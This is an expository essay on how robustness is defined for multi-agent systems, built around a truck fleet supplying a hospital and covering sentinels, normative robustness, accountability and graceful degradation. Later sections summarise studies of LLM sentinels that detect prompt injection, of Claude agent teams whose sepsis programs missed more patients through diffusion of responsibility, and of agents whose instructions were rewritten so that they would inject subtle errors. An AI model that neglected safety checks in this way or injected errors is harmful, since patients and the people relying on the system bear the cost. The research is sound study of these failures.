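The definition has no degrees, since a system either stays out of B in every permitted run or does not. This is a weakness when comparing two systems that both fail, as P and Q do when any four trucks can be lost.

There are 210 ways to choose four trucks out of ten, and 84 of them include the dispatcher's truck. If all the choices are equally likely, the hospital therefore stays supplied under P in 60 per cent of cases and runs out on day 2 in the other 40 per cent. Under Q it runs out in every case, but not until day 17.

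P's failures are much worse than Q's. Over 30 days the hospital needs 1,800 units. Q supplies 30 × 54 = 1,620, so even with the initial stock of 100 the hospital is 80 units short. Without its dispatcher, P supplies nothing, and the hospital is 1,700 units short. P's average shortfall over all 210 cases is 0.4 × 1,700 = 680 units, more than eight times Q's. Most hospitals would presumably prefer Q, but the formula gives the same result for both fleets.

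A designer can measure degrees of robustness in several ways, and the choice of measure again affects the ranking. Q can lose any three trucks before the hospital is at risk, while P may not survive the loss of even one. In the worst case, the stock also lasts longer under Q. However, P survives a larger share of the possible four-truck losses. The definition that White reports includes none of these measures.

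For some conditions, a designer wants a definition without degrees. A reactor design is unacceptable if it melts down even slightly, or in even a small share of the foreseeable cases. The hospital is less clear, since being 2 units short on day 17 might mean postponing a few routine operations, while having no supplies on day 3 could kill patients. If only the second outcome is intolerable, the designer could define B as the hospital receiving less than, say, half of its daily needs. Q would then be robust to the loss of any four trucks, and P would still fail.

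### The list of undesirable conditions

Whether a system counts as robust depends on B, and it is easy to leave a condition out of B. The quote manager's two conditions rule out quotes for customers with bad credit or for illegal services, but not quotes so low that the company loses money on every installation. A system that issued only such quotes could still count as robust.

It may help to list the acceptable states instead of the unacceptable ones. The reactor's temperature range of 0 to 100 excludes every other temperature, including ones the designer never considered. But this protects only against surprises in the quantities that someone chose to measure, so a temperature limit would not rule out an unsafe pressure.

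A condition about what the agents have on record can also hold without preventing harm. In the method of Wooldridge and colleagues, a safety condition is typically about information that the role has permission to use. The quote manager reads a customer's credit rating from the agent that vets customers instead of checking the customer's finances itself. If a faulty vetting agent gives a good rating to a customer who cannot pay, the quote manager can issue a quote without breaching its condition, because the rating on record was good, but the condition has not protected the company.

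The hospital has the same problem if its stock is a number in a database. The number may include crates with smashed contents, or 20 units that a truck reported as delivered but left at the wrong entrance. A designer could define the undesirable condition by the usable supplies on the shelf, but some agent would then need a way to check the shelf.

Adding more conditions can also create conflicts between them. Suppose the fleet must never let the hospital run out and must never drive on icy roads. If the roads are icy for two days, the fleet has to breach one of these conditions, so no fleet can be robust once F includes ice that lasts that long. The formula does not rank the conditions by importance, so the designer has to decide in advance which one to relax, for example by allowing trucks onto icy roads when the hospital has less than a day's supplies.

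### When achieving a goal counts as safety

In a 2011 poster, *Robustness for MultiAgent Systems in Hostile Environments*, White had already defined robustness as maintaining safety responsibilities, citing only Wooldridge and colleagues for the idea. In the poster's context, White writes, the responsibilities are to ensure that agents achieve their intentions, meaning the goals they have decided to pursue.

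This stretches the term, because achieving a goal is something good happening, which makes it a liveness responsibility by the distinction in the 1999 paper. If a truck has decided to supply the hospital but is stopped at the side of the road, nothing irreversible has happened, and the truck may still get there.

The poster then concludes more narrowly that in a robust system, whenever an agent selects a goal, it has the capabilities to achieve it. This does describe a safety responsibility, because an agent breaches it at a definite moment, when it selects a goal it cannot achieve. White wants agents to stay in a "state of readiness" and deal with damage before it affects any goal. For example, a truck would replace a worn tyre before accepting another delivery.

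Being ready when it selects a goal does not guarantee that an agent will achieve it. A truck can set out with good tyres, a full tank and a clear road, but a landslip may still stop it. A truck with a worn tyre may arrive without trouble. White allows for this uncertainty by giving each capability a confidence between 0 and 1, based on what the agent believes about its surroundings, and a ready agent can fail unless that confidence is 1.

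The objection about idle systems also applies to readiness, because an agent that never selects a goal never lacks the means to achieve one. The poster lists three reactions to damage. The agent can pass the task to another agent, make a new plan, or drop its obligation and notify the agent that was depending on it. The third can be sensible, for instance if the agent was only a backup. But if every truck in a fleet dropped its deliveries as soon as a problem appeared, the fleet would score very well on readiness even though the hospital received no supplies.

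A better way to include goals in the definition is to give each one a deadline. The poster proposes evaluating agents by their success in achieving goals within specified time constraints. "The hospital receives its delivery by noon" is a safety responsibility, because if noon passes without a delivery, the fleet has permanently breached it. A designer can therefore include such goals in B without stretching the meaning of "safety responsibility". An idle fleet would then fail as soon as it missed its first deadline.

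The drawback is that the requirement becomes very strict. If the fleet has to make 90 deliveries a day on time, it is not robust if a single delivery is late or if it loses a truck that the others cannot cover for. The goal achievement rate that White used in the later thesis is less strict, because one late delivery lowers it only slightly.

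## Who keeps a safety responsibility when an agent fails

Suppose that in design Q, the fleet without a dispatcher, one truck is responsible for checking the hospital's store every evening and telling the others how many loads to bring the next day. The others serve different customers unless they hear from it. If this truck breaks down, the remaining nine can still make 81 deliveries a day, more than the 60 the hospital needs. But none of them goes to the hospital, which runs out of supplies on day 2.

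The fleet had enough trucks to meet its safety responsibility, but that responsibility was assigned to an agent that had failed. Another truck could take over checking the store, but only if some agent noticed that the job was vacant and filled it.

### Sentinels

Hägg (1997) proposed giving this work to sentinels, agents that watch the critical functions of a multi-agent system. According to *Domain-Independent Exception Handling Services That Increase Robustness in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Klein and Dellarocas, 2000), a sentinel can intervene by choosing a different method for solving the problem, excluding a faulty agent, or reporting to a human operator. A sentinel at the trucks' depot could listen for the nightly message about the hospital's store. If no message came by eight o'clock, it could give the duty to another truck.

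To do this, the sentinel needs access to the trucks' messages, a description of what should happen each evening, and the authority to give a truck a new duty. Klein and Dellarocas object that designers have to customise such sentinels for every new application, since one built for hospital stores is no use in a factory. A sentinel can also miss a lapse in any duty that its designer did not consider critical.

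*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) revives the idea for language models. Its sentinels look for problems such as prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions), invented facts and leaks of private data. In a simulation with 162 synthetic attacks, the sentinels detected the attack attempts. This is encouraging, but a lapsed duty may be harder to detect than an attack because it may leave no message for a sentinel to find.

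A sentinel's alert is useful only if it reaches agents that can act on it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) points out that without a common format, each sentinel needs its own connection to the coordinator, the agent that can quarantine others, and other agents do not learn about a quarantine until someone tells each of them. The protocol provides a shared format for these reports.

### A shared service for handling exceptions

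Klein and Dellarocas wanted an exception-handling service that designers could reuse in any application. They use "exception" for any departure from a system's ideal behaviour, such as an agent dying, a message getting lost or an agent cheating. Most earlier designers had built exception handlers into each agent, which Klein and Dellarocas call the "survivalist" approach. This makes agents complicated and is unrealistic in an open system, where nobody can ensure that other people's agents contain the right handlers. An ordinary agent also lacks the authority to shut down a malicious one.

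In the alternative "citizen" approach, agents follow simple, optimistic rules and leave most exceptions to shared institutions, as people leave most crimes to the police. The same institutions can serve different tasks because many exceptions depend on how agents coordinate, not on what they are working on.

The main example is the Contract Net, a widely used protocol in which an agent with a task invites bids, picks a winner and waits for the result. The winner may subcontract parts of the task in the same way. If the winner dies, its customer waits for a result that will never come, its subcontractors carry on with work that no longer has a purpose, and the directory of available agents keeps recommending it. These problems occur whether the agents are trucks or factory machines.

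Klein and Dellarocas look for exceptions systematically by listing every role in a system, including the communications network, and the commitments each role needs from the others. They then ask how each commitment could fail. A message, for instance, can have the wrong content, go to the wrong place or arrive at the wrong time. They found 17 commitments between agents in the Contract Net, and more than 300 types of exception across the protocols they studied. The safety definition of robustness needs a stated set of faults, F, and their method is a practical way to draw one up.

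In their design, each agent that joins the system gets its own sentinel, which passes on all its messages. When an agent wins a task, its sentinel registers the commitment with a shared record called the contract notary, and then checks regularly that the agent is still working. If the agent dies, the sentinel:

- removes it from the directory
- tells the customer to invite new bids
- finds out from the notary which subtasks the dead agent had handed out, and cancels them
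- reports the death to a reputation server, in case the agent later rejoins

If the hospital's own agent had put the evening stock check out to bid, this service would find another truck to do the check soon after the first truck failed.

Klein and Dellarocas compared a simplified version of the service with the usual survivalist method, in which a customer waits for a fixed time and then tries again. In a simulation with long tasks and few subcontractors, average completion times when agents died were nearly four times as long with the survivalist method as with the service. These conditions probably favour the service, because a customer with a long task has to wait a long time before it can assume that a silent subcontractor is dead, and having some subcontractors do pointless work does more harm when they are scarce.

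The service requires little of the agents, mainly that they respond to "are you alive?" and "cancel task X". Diagnosis is harder, because a late result may mean that the subcontractor has died, the message got lost, or no agent has the necessary skill. Each problem needs a different response, and Klein and Dellarocas left open how to tell them apart. Their sentinels also treat agents as black boxes, so a sentinel could discover that a truck has not reported on the hospital's store, but not that the truck has counted crates of smashed supplies.

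### An auction with unreliable messages

In *Towards robust multi-agent systems*, Parsons and Klein (2004) tested the citizen approach on a double auction, a market in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices. A trade is possible when a bid is higher than an asking price. Their simulated market had 10 buyers and 10 sellers, each trading a single good with a randomly chosen private value. Messages between the traders and the auctioneer took time to arrive.

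Parsons and Klein introduced two kinds of error. In one, some of the auctioneer's opening calls got lost, so some traders never learned that the auction had begun. In the other, bids and asking prices arrived corrupted. For each kind, they ran the auction without errors, with uncorrected errors, and with errors that the sentinels corrected. They repeated this for five bidding strategies, mostly with 200 runs each.

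A trader's sentinel can detect a lost call without knowing anything about the trader. If price quotes arrive before any opening call, it works with the auctioneer's sentinel to have the call resent. A simple parity check is enough to detect corrupted messages, which the sender's sentinel then resends.

Parsons and Klein measured efficiency as the traders' total profit divided by the highest total they could have made. If the best possible trades would have earned 100 and the traders earned 80, efficiency is 0.8. They also counted messages, as a measure of how much computing was needed.

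| | Efficiency | Number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Lost calls, uncorrected | fell significantly for four of the five strategies | fell, because some traders were missing |
| Lost calls, corrected | returned to normal for three of those four; unclear for the other | returned to normal |
| Corrupted offers, uncorrected | fell slightly for two strategies | rose |
| Corrupted offers, corrected | returned to normal | mostly rose further |

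Correcting lost calls therefore added no significant cost, while correcting corrupted offers added a significant cost for a much smaller gain. An operator with a limited budget would presumably correct lost calls first.

Lost calls significantly affected every strategy except the crudest. Its traders made random offers, even at a loss, so removing an offer was as likely to prevent a loss as a profit. The market kept its efficiency under this fault only because its efficiency was already so low. Anyone who measured robustness purely by the drop in performance would rank this strategy above the four better ones.

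Parsons and Klein introduced errors into the auction's messages but not into the sentinels, so the experiment shows that sentinels can repair a market's messages when the sentinels are working.

### How many agents have to obey

A fleet might not need a sentinel if every truck had a standing rule to serve the hospital first. The hospital would stay supplied as long as enough trucks obeyed. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) studies how many agents, and which ones, must obey a set of rules for the rules to achieve their purpose. An agent may disobey because it never received the rules, because disobeying benefits it, or because it is malicious. Penalties only partly solve this, since disobedience can be hard to detect and penalties can be hard to impose across borders.

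Ågotnes and colleagues represent a system as a graph K whose points are states and whose arrows are moves between them. Each arrow is labelled with the agent that makes the move. A normative system η is a set of forbidden arrows, and its objective φ is a formula about how the system may develop. If only the agents in a group C obey, the graph loses only their forbidden arrows. The resulting graph is written K † (η ↾ C).

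A group C is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all its members obey, whatever anyone else does:

K † (η ↾ C′) ⊨ φ, for every group C′ that contains C

C is necessary if the objective can hold only when all its members obey:

if K † (η ↾ C′) ⊨ φ, then C′ contains C, for every group C′

In the example, a computer room has one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. The rule is that an agent that holds everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. The objective is that every agent always gets another chance to hold everything it needs.

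If a disobeys, it can keep the printer forever and b can never work. If b disobeys, it can block a in the same way, so both a and b are necessary. But they are not sufficient, because c and d could keep both scanners. If either c or d also obeys, one scanner stays in circulation, so {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are sufficient.

Ågotnes and colleagues also define robustness by how many agents obey the rules, regardless of which ones. Rules are k-sufficient if the objective holds whenever any k or more agents obey, and k-necessary if it can hold only when at least k do. Rules that are both are k-robust. The "resilience" of the rules is the largest number of agents that can disobey, whichever ones they are, without defeating the objective. (Kott and Abdelzaher's "resiliency" is instead about recovery.) The computer room has a resilience of 0 because agent a can defeat the objective alone. If agent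 a leaves, any two of the remaining three are sufficient and resilience rises to 1. Removing an agent can therefore make a system more robust if it also removes a conflict over resources. An agent that crashes while holding the printer does not help in this way, because it blocks agent b just as a disobedient agent would.

In design Q, seven trucks are enough to keep the hospital supplied, but six are not. If every truck follows "hospital first", the rule is 7-robust with a resilience of 3. If the trucks go to the hospital only when one particular truck tells them to, that truck becomes necessary and resilience falls to 0, even though the fleet is the same size.

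Some conditions specify both particular agents and how many are needed, so Ågotnes and colleagues also use logical formulas to describe which groups are enough. In one of their examples, a plant will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. For the trucks, the formula would be "the group includes the truck that checks the store, and has at least seven members".

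These properties are hard to check by computer. Deciding whether a group is sufficient, whether a group is necessary, or whether rules are k-robust is co-NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer every case in time polynomial in the size of the system. It is harder still to decide whether any set of rules would make a given reliable group sufficient. That problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

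Part of the difficulty comes from objectives that require something to be possible, because extra obedience can remove the arrows that made it possible. A safety responsibility instead requires that nothing bad happens on any path through the graph, and removing arrows cannot create a bad path. For objectives of this kind, Ågotnes and colleagues prove that checking whether a named group is sufficient takes only polynomial time. Checking every group of a given size can still take too long, since ten trucks form only 120 groups of seven, but 100 agents form about 10²⁹ groups of fifty.

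A designer can use this analysis to find which agents a safety responsibility depends on. The analysis needs a complete model of the states and moves, which is unlikely to exist for an open market, and it does not provide a replacement for an agent that stops obeying.

### A duty to report

Penalties are even less useful when an agent fails through no fault of its own. *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that cannot deliver a parcel because a fallen tree blocks the only road, which punishing the agent would not clear. Often the agent that discovers a problem has to rely on another agent to fix it, and that agent may not know about the problem. Baldoni and colleagues therefore require agents to report perturbations to those responsible for handling them.

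An accountability agreement, AA(x, y, r, u), means that once condition r holds, agent y may ask agent x for an account of process u, and x must give one. Agent x must also be able to know what happened, either because it carries out u itself or because it can ask the agents that do. In a yoghurt factory, for example, a supervisor can account to a user for the filling of a cup because the filling machine accounts to the supervisor.

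Their definition of robustness treats a job as a workflow, a formula that describes which events have to happen and in what order. A delivery could be:

u = load · drive · unload

The dots mean "before". After each event e, u/e is the part of the workflow u that remains. If nothing remains, the result is ⊤ and the job is complete. If the job has become impossible, the result is 0. Suppose the truck loads but then cannot drive (the event ¬drive) because of a landslip. The sequence (load, ¬drive) reduces u to 0, so it is an account of a perturbation, written u!.

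A recovery strategy h(u!) consists of the events in the account followed by a recovery event, such as sending another truck:

h(u!) = load · ¬drive · sendOther

The original workflow is not robust to this perturbation, but u ∨ h(u!) is, where ∨ means "or". It is complete if the delivery goes to plan, and also if the delivery fails and another truck sets out:

(u ∨ h(u!)) / (load, ¬drive, sendOther) = ⊤

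Baldoni and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the perturbation affects only a part v of a larger workflow u. If a sequence of events completes u, then replacing the events that complete v with the account of v's failure, followed by the recovery event, gives a sequence that completes u ∨ h(v!). They also prove that if the right accountability agreements are in place, the account can reach the agent in charge of recovery. As with the safety definition, a system either meets this definition or does not.

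"Complete" here means that the workflow ends in an acceptable state, which may fall short of the original job. When the yoghurt factory in the example runs out of stock at the lid stage, the recovery event is ordering more, which completes the workflow even though the cup still has no lid. Sending another truck likewise completes the delivery formula before anything reaches the hospital. A designer who wants completion to mean that the hospital has its supplies would have to choose their arrival as the recovery event.

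The approach also works only for perturbations with a known treatment, as Baldoni and colleagues acknowledge. The recovery can fail too, and although a designer can add a second strategy for that failure and a third in case the second fails, the series has to end somewhere. A dead agent, moreover, cannot report. A sentinel is better at detecting this kind of failure, while a report is better at explaining why a living agent is stuck, so a fleet has good reason to use both.

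### When every agent does its own job

A safety responsibility can also lapse when no agent has broken down. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single language-model agents with teams of the same model. In each team, a manager split the work into eight parts and eight coders did one part each. They tested five Claude models, running most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

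In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to work from, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested the program on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of these cases. The business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, where treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. No program could meet both goals, because catching 95 per cent of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

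The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was largest, at 59 percentage points, for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the others. A model's ability is therefore a poor predictor of how safely a team of its copies will behave.

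Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would miss patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these three things less often. Accounting for them removed 84 per cent of the average gap on the sepsis task, but only 16 per cent on the recommender task. These shares do not prove causation, because the experiment did not assign the behaviours at random.

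They then tried several changes to the teams. A designated safety lead was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the safety of the whole program and permission to change any part of it. A safety document was a statement of the system's safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table gives the estimated improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points of the safety score, across all five models:

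| | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, naming a lead was enough to close the average gap, although it worked unevenly for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. On the recommender task, a lead alone made almost no difference, but a lead with a document closed about two thirds of the gap. When teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised their ethics scores above those of a single agent. The case for naming a lead is therefore good, but the benefit varies by task, and all the evidence comes from one family of models.

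Two similar rules failed to close the gap on the sepsis task. One told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and the other required coders to report any safety concern to the manager. In ordinary teams, an agent noticed the harm in only about 27 per cent of sepsis runs on average, so a coder would often have had nothing to report. The accountability approach therefore needs to require agents to check for harm as well as report it.

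### When the watcher fails

A common objection to sentinels, coordinators and safety leads is that each may become a new single point of failure, like the dispatcher's truck in design P.

The sentinel at the depot in design Q only watches and does not dispatch the trucks, so they carry on as before if it fails. The hospital is then at risk only if the truck that checks its store fails as well. If the truck and the sentinel are each out of action on 1 per cent of days and their failures are independent, both are out on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of days, or one day in 10,000. Without a sentinel, the hospital would be at risk on one day in 100.

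The calculation holds only if the truck and the sentinel fail independently. If they use the same radio mast, and the mast is down on 0.1 per cent of days, the duty lapses on about one day in 900. The sentinel still helps, but much less, and adding copies of it would not help on days when the mast is down, because they would use the same mast.

The objection is stronger when a watcher relays messages between agents. Klein and Dellarocas's sentinels pass on all of their agents' messages, so a sentinel that dies can cut off a working agent. With one sentinel per agent, only that agent is cut off. All agents share the notary and the reputation server, but these are essentially databases, which engineers know how to replicate. Klein and Dellarocas suggest that each sentinel could have another sentinel watching it and a replacement ready to take over. They describe this as a preliminary analysis,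 not a tested design. Three sentinels can watch one another in a ring, which avoids an endless chain of watchers, but something that disables all three would go unnoticed.

A watcher that acts wrongly can do more harm than one that stops. If a faulty coordinator quarantines four healthy trucks in design Q, the hospital runs out on day 17, just as if all four had broken down. Under *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, only the coordinator or a human operator can clear a quarantine that the coordinator has imposed. This prevents a broken agent from declaring itself healthy, but if the coordinator stops after a mistaken quarantine, the healthy trucks have to wait for a human. The protocol requires sentinels and coordinators to send heartbeats like any other agent, so others can at least detect that one has stopped.

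The analysis by Ågotnes and colleagues gives a precise test for a single point of failure, as long as the model includes the watchers as agents. An agent is a single point of failure if it is necessary, and no agent is necessary if two groups with no members in common are each sufficient. A less demanding remedy for design Q is to give several trucks the duty of checking the hospital's store and let any of them call on the others. Two such trucks raise the fleet's resilience from 0 to 1, and four return it to 3, the level it had when every truck served the hospital without being asked.

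Redundancy and diffusion of responsibility conflict here. The formal model assumes that a truck that obeys the rule will check the store no matter how many others have the same duty. Srinivasan and colleagues' coders were less reliable than the model would suggest when all eight shared the responsibility, and naming one of them worked better. Likewise, four trucks with the same duty might each leave the check to the other three.

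A designer can avoid much of this conflict by naming one truck as the lead and fixing the order in which the others would replace it. The next truck in line does nothing while it receives the lead's heartbeat signal and takes over when the signal stops. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test teams whose lead fails, so it is unclear how well language models would follow this arrangement.

The deputy also needs a rule for how long to wait before taking over. If it takes over too early, both trucks may order 60 loads for the next day, and the fleet would use all 90 of its deliveries on a hospital that needs 60. Other customers would get nothing, but the hospital would be safe, so a short wait makes sense for this duty. A long wait would be better if the duty were to give a patient a drug, because a double dose could be worse than a late one.

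## Graceful degradation and the market experiments behind it

The third main definition of robustness, used by Hahn and colleagues, is the graceful degradation of a system's performance under perturbation. For example, a fleet that loses a tenth of its trucks degrades gracefully if it also loses a tenth of its deliveries, but not if it stops delivering altogether.

The definition was made for markets in which self-interested agents assign tasks to one another. Customers place orders, each with a deadline and often several types of task. Providers have the resources for only some types, so they may have to pass on parts of the orders they accept. For example, a truck with a refrigerated trailer might accept an order for a mountain village and pay a truck with snow chains to do the last stretch. The model limits messages, so agents cannot contact everyone, and some agents may be malicious.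 A provider therefore needs to know reliable partners and be known as reliable itself.

Hahn and colleagues credit three performance measures to the 2001 paper by Schillo, Bürckert and colleagues, the one that White cites for the safety-based definition:

- the number of messages that agents need to match tasks with providers
- the rate of jobs that no provider takes on
- the rate of jobs that a provider takes on but fails to complete

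The failure rate and the number of unassigned jobs have to be read together. Suppose one market leaves 20 of 100 jobs unassigned and completes the other 80, while another leaves 2 unassigned and fails at 5 of the remaining 98. The first market has a failure rate of zero, but the second completes 93 jobs. Counting unassigned jobs also reveals idle systems, which can pass the safety definition but leave every job unassigned.

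The perturbations are a growing population of agents, a change in the tasks customers want, and agents dropping out. Only the last involves a failure. A market can come under strain just by attracting more agents. If customers announce every order to every truck, a market of 200 trucks needs 200 messages per order before any truck replies. If the trucks form 20 firms of ten, a customer can contact the 20 firms instead, and the winning firm needs at most nine more messages to reach its other members.

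### How gradual the decline has to be

The definition does not specify how much loss is allowed, since "graceful" has no number attached. One way to make it precise is to limit what any single further loss can cost. Let D(k) be the fleet's daily deliveries after it has lost k trucks. The decline is graceful, for a chosen limit c, if:

D(k) − D(k + 1) ≤ c, for every k and whichever truck fails next

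Design Q, the fleet without a dispatcher, meets this condition with c = 9, because each lost truck reduces deliveries by 9. Losing an ordinary truck reduces Design P's deliveries by 10, but losing the dispatcher's truck can reduce them by as many as 100, so Design P meets the condition only if c is as large as its whole baseline.

Averages can hide this difference. If k trucks fail at random, P's dispatcher survives in (10 − k)/10 of cases, and the fleet then makes 10(10 − k) deliveries. In all other cases it makes none. The average is:

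(10 − k)/10 × 10(10 − k) = (10 − k)²

P's average therefore falls smoothly from 100 to 81, 64, 49 and 36 as it loses its first four trucks, but no individual fleet declines this way. Each fleet loses 10 deliveries with each truck that fails until the dispatcher's truck fails, and then it makes no deliveries at all. An experimenter who looked only at averages could easily mistake P for a system that degrades gracefully.

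### From free market to corporation

Schillo and co-workers took four forms of organisation from sociological studies of transport and logistics, and later added a fifth, the corporation, to complete the range. In their model, an organisation is a "holon", a group of agents that outsiders can address as if it were one agent. One or more members act as its head, representing the group and coordinating the other members.

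The forms differ in how members pass on tasks, who represents them, how they share profits and how the organisation can end:

| Form | Passing on tasks | Head | Sharing profits | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | payment | one agent or all | payment | the task is done |
| Virtual enterprise | payment or gifts | all members | payment or gifts | a member objects |
| Alliance | payment or gifts | one, by vote | agreed shares | a member pays to end it |
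| Strategic network | authority | one | agreed shares | a member gives notice |
| Group | authority | one | fixed income | the head gives notice |
| Corporation | members merge | one | members merge | never |

A "gift" is a deliberate departure from the market price, such as carrying a load for less than it is worth. Schillo and Fischer (2004) explain in *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation* that the giver hopes for a favour in return, and learns something about the relationship whether or not it receives one.

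Schillo and Fischer also distinguish several kinds of autonomy that an agent can lose by joining an organisation. A truck in a virtual enterprise loses only some goal autonomy, because it may no longer carry, say, refrigerated goods for a rival organisation. It can still speak for the enterprise and can dissolve the enterprise by objecting. In an alliance, it gives up representational autonomy, because an elected head deals with customers on its behalf. In a strategic network, the head can also order it to take or refuse jobs, and may plan its work.

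A truck in a group works for no other organisation, receives a fixed income and cannot dissolve the group. In a corporation, it no longer exists as a separate agent, which Schillo and Fischer call a loss of processing autonomy.

They also note that having several heads avoids a single point of failure, but having only one may make the organisation easier to contact and coordinate. The same trade-off applies to Design P, which has its dispatcher on one truck.

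### What happened in the markets

Hahn and colleagues summarise several sets of simulations, giving the direction of the results but not their size. In a 2002 thesis, Knabe compared forms of organisation with a free market, mostly without perturbation. Every form left fewer tasks unassigned and needed fewer messages than the market. The more hierarchical forms did better, but the forms differed much less from one another than from the market. When Schillo and Spresny increased the number of agents and made the tasks more complex, the number of messages rose much less if agents could form organisations than if they could only trade.

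Schillo, Knabe and Fischer then removed 5 per cent of the agents after several rounds. Organisations failed at fewer tasks than the market because they could recover the tasks of missing members. The more hierarchical forms were especially good at this, except for the corporation, which was the most hierarchical.

Hahn and colleagues do not explain the exception, but the merger itself is a likely cause. If each agent has a 5 per cent chance of dropping out, a group of ten trucks loses at least one member in about 40 per cent of cases, but usually has nine left to take over the work. Ten trucks merged into one agent drop out in only 5 per cent of cases, but then no member is left to take over. Authority over separate agents therefore seems to help with drop-outs, but merging them into one agent removes the spare capacity needed for recovery.

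The experiment tested only one level of loss, so it cannot show whether the decline was graceful. A form that does best when 5 per cent of agents disappear might collapse at 20 per cent, for instance if that loss removes most of the heads.

When the tasks changed, hierarchy became a disadvantage. Further experiments, unpublished at the time, measured the price of an order. Organisations were cheaper than the market before the change. They were more expensive for a few rounds afterwards because they had specialised in products that customers no longer wanted. They then became cheaper again, and the less hierarchical an organisation was, the faster its prices fell.

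Which form is cheapest then depends on how often the tasks change. Suppose a market charges 10 per delivery at all times. A hierarchical organisation charges 8, but 12 for the first three days after a change. A flatter organisation charges 9, but 12 for the first day. For a customer who needs one delivery a day, the total cost over the L days between two changes is:

- market: 10L
- flatter organisation: 9L + 3
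- hierarchical organisation: 8L + 12

The market is cheapest if the tasks change more often than every 3 days, the flatter organisation if they change every 3 to 9 days, and the hierarchical organisation if they change less often than that. The prices are invented, but they show how it is possible for no form to be best in every situation, as Hahn and colleagues found.

An organisational form that is good for the market may also fail to attract members. In Knabe's simulations, the more hierarchical organisations left fewer tasks unassigned but did not earn more than the flexible ones, partly because agents preferred partners they already knew. Members of organisations that allowed outside work also often traded on their own account, which lowered the organisation's income. Self-interested agents will give up autonomy only if they expect to gain from it, so the designer of an open market cannot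 assume that agents will adopt the most robust form.

### The search for better forms

The five organisations and the market are only a few of the possible combinations. Hahn and colleagues list the options for eight attributes, including the number of heads and the rules for leaving, and multiply them:

3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 19,440

They proposed to search these forms with a genetic algorithm. Each agent would start with a "chromosome" of eight genes, one for each attribute. After some rounds of trading, the algorithm would select the chromosomes that had performed best, recombine them in pairs and change a few genes at random. The new generation would then trade.

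The paper has no results because the software was still being built. Hahn's undated talk abstract, *Improving Theory*, repeats the plan and adds the aim of explaining why some forms are more robust than others. It has no results either, and none seem to have followed.

The definition does not set the relative importance of saving messages, completing jobs, coping with drop-outs and adapting to new tasks. Someone would have had to decide this before the search could choose the best chromosome, because a chromosome that saves messages may fail at more jobs, and one that copes with drop-outs may adapt slowly to new tasks.

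### Language-model teams with a faulty member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) later compared similar structures in teams of language models in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They tested six existing systems, two for each of three structures. In a linear team, messages go one way along a chain. In a flat team, all the agents talk to one another. In a hierarchical team, a higher-level agent stands above others that talk among themselves. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging the quality of text.

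Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty at a time without telling the others. They either rewrote its instructions to make it produce subtle mistakes or inserted errors directly into its messages. Average performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 per cent in flat teams and 23.7 per cent in linear teams. The three structures ranked in the same order for both methods and both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for hierarchical teams under the two methods.

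This resembles the market result, but the mechanism is different. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same subtask. In one of the hierarchical systems, two agents debate and a third judges, so if one debater is wrong, the judge still has the other's answer. In a linear team, no other agent offers an alternative to the coder's answer, so the coder's errors pass directly to the agents after it.

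The small average drop in hierarchical teams includes some gains. In the debating system, inserted errors improved performance at judging text by up to 12.1 per cent, perhaps because they broke up repetitive discussions. Sometimes an obvious error led another agent to ask for a correction, which also removed an older mistake. If a system works better when damaged, its undamaged version could be improved, and someone who measured only decline would miss this.

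The faulty agents in the main experiment were all workers. In a smaller coding test, Huang and colleagues compared faulty workers with faulty agents that assign the work. Camel, a flat team of two, scored 29.3 when the agent that writes the code was faulty and 25.3 when the agent that instructs it was. MetaGPT, a linear team modelled on a software company, scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) likewise attributes the fragility of centrally led teams mainly to the orchestrator, the agent that plans and assigns the work. Huang and colleagues did not repeat this test on the hierarchical systems, so their ranking covers the failure of workers but not of the agent that directs them.

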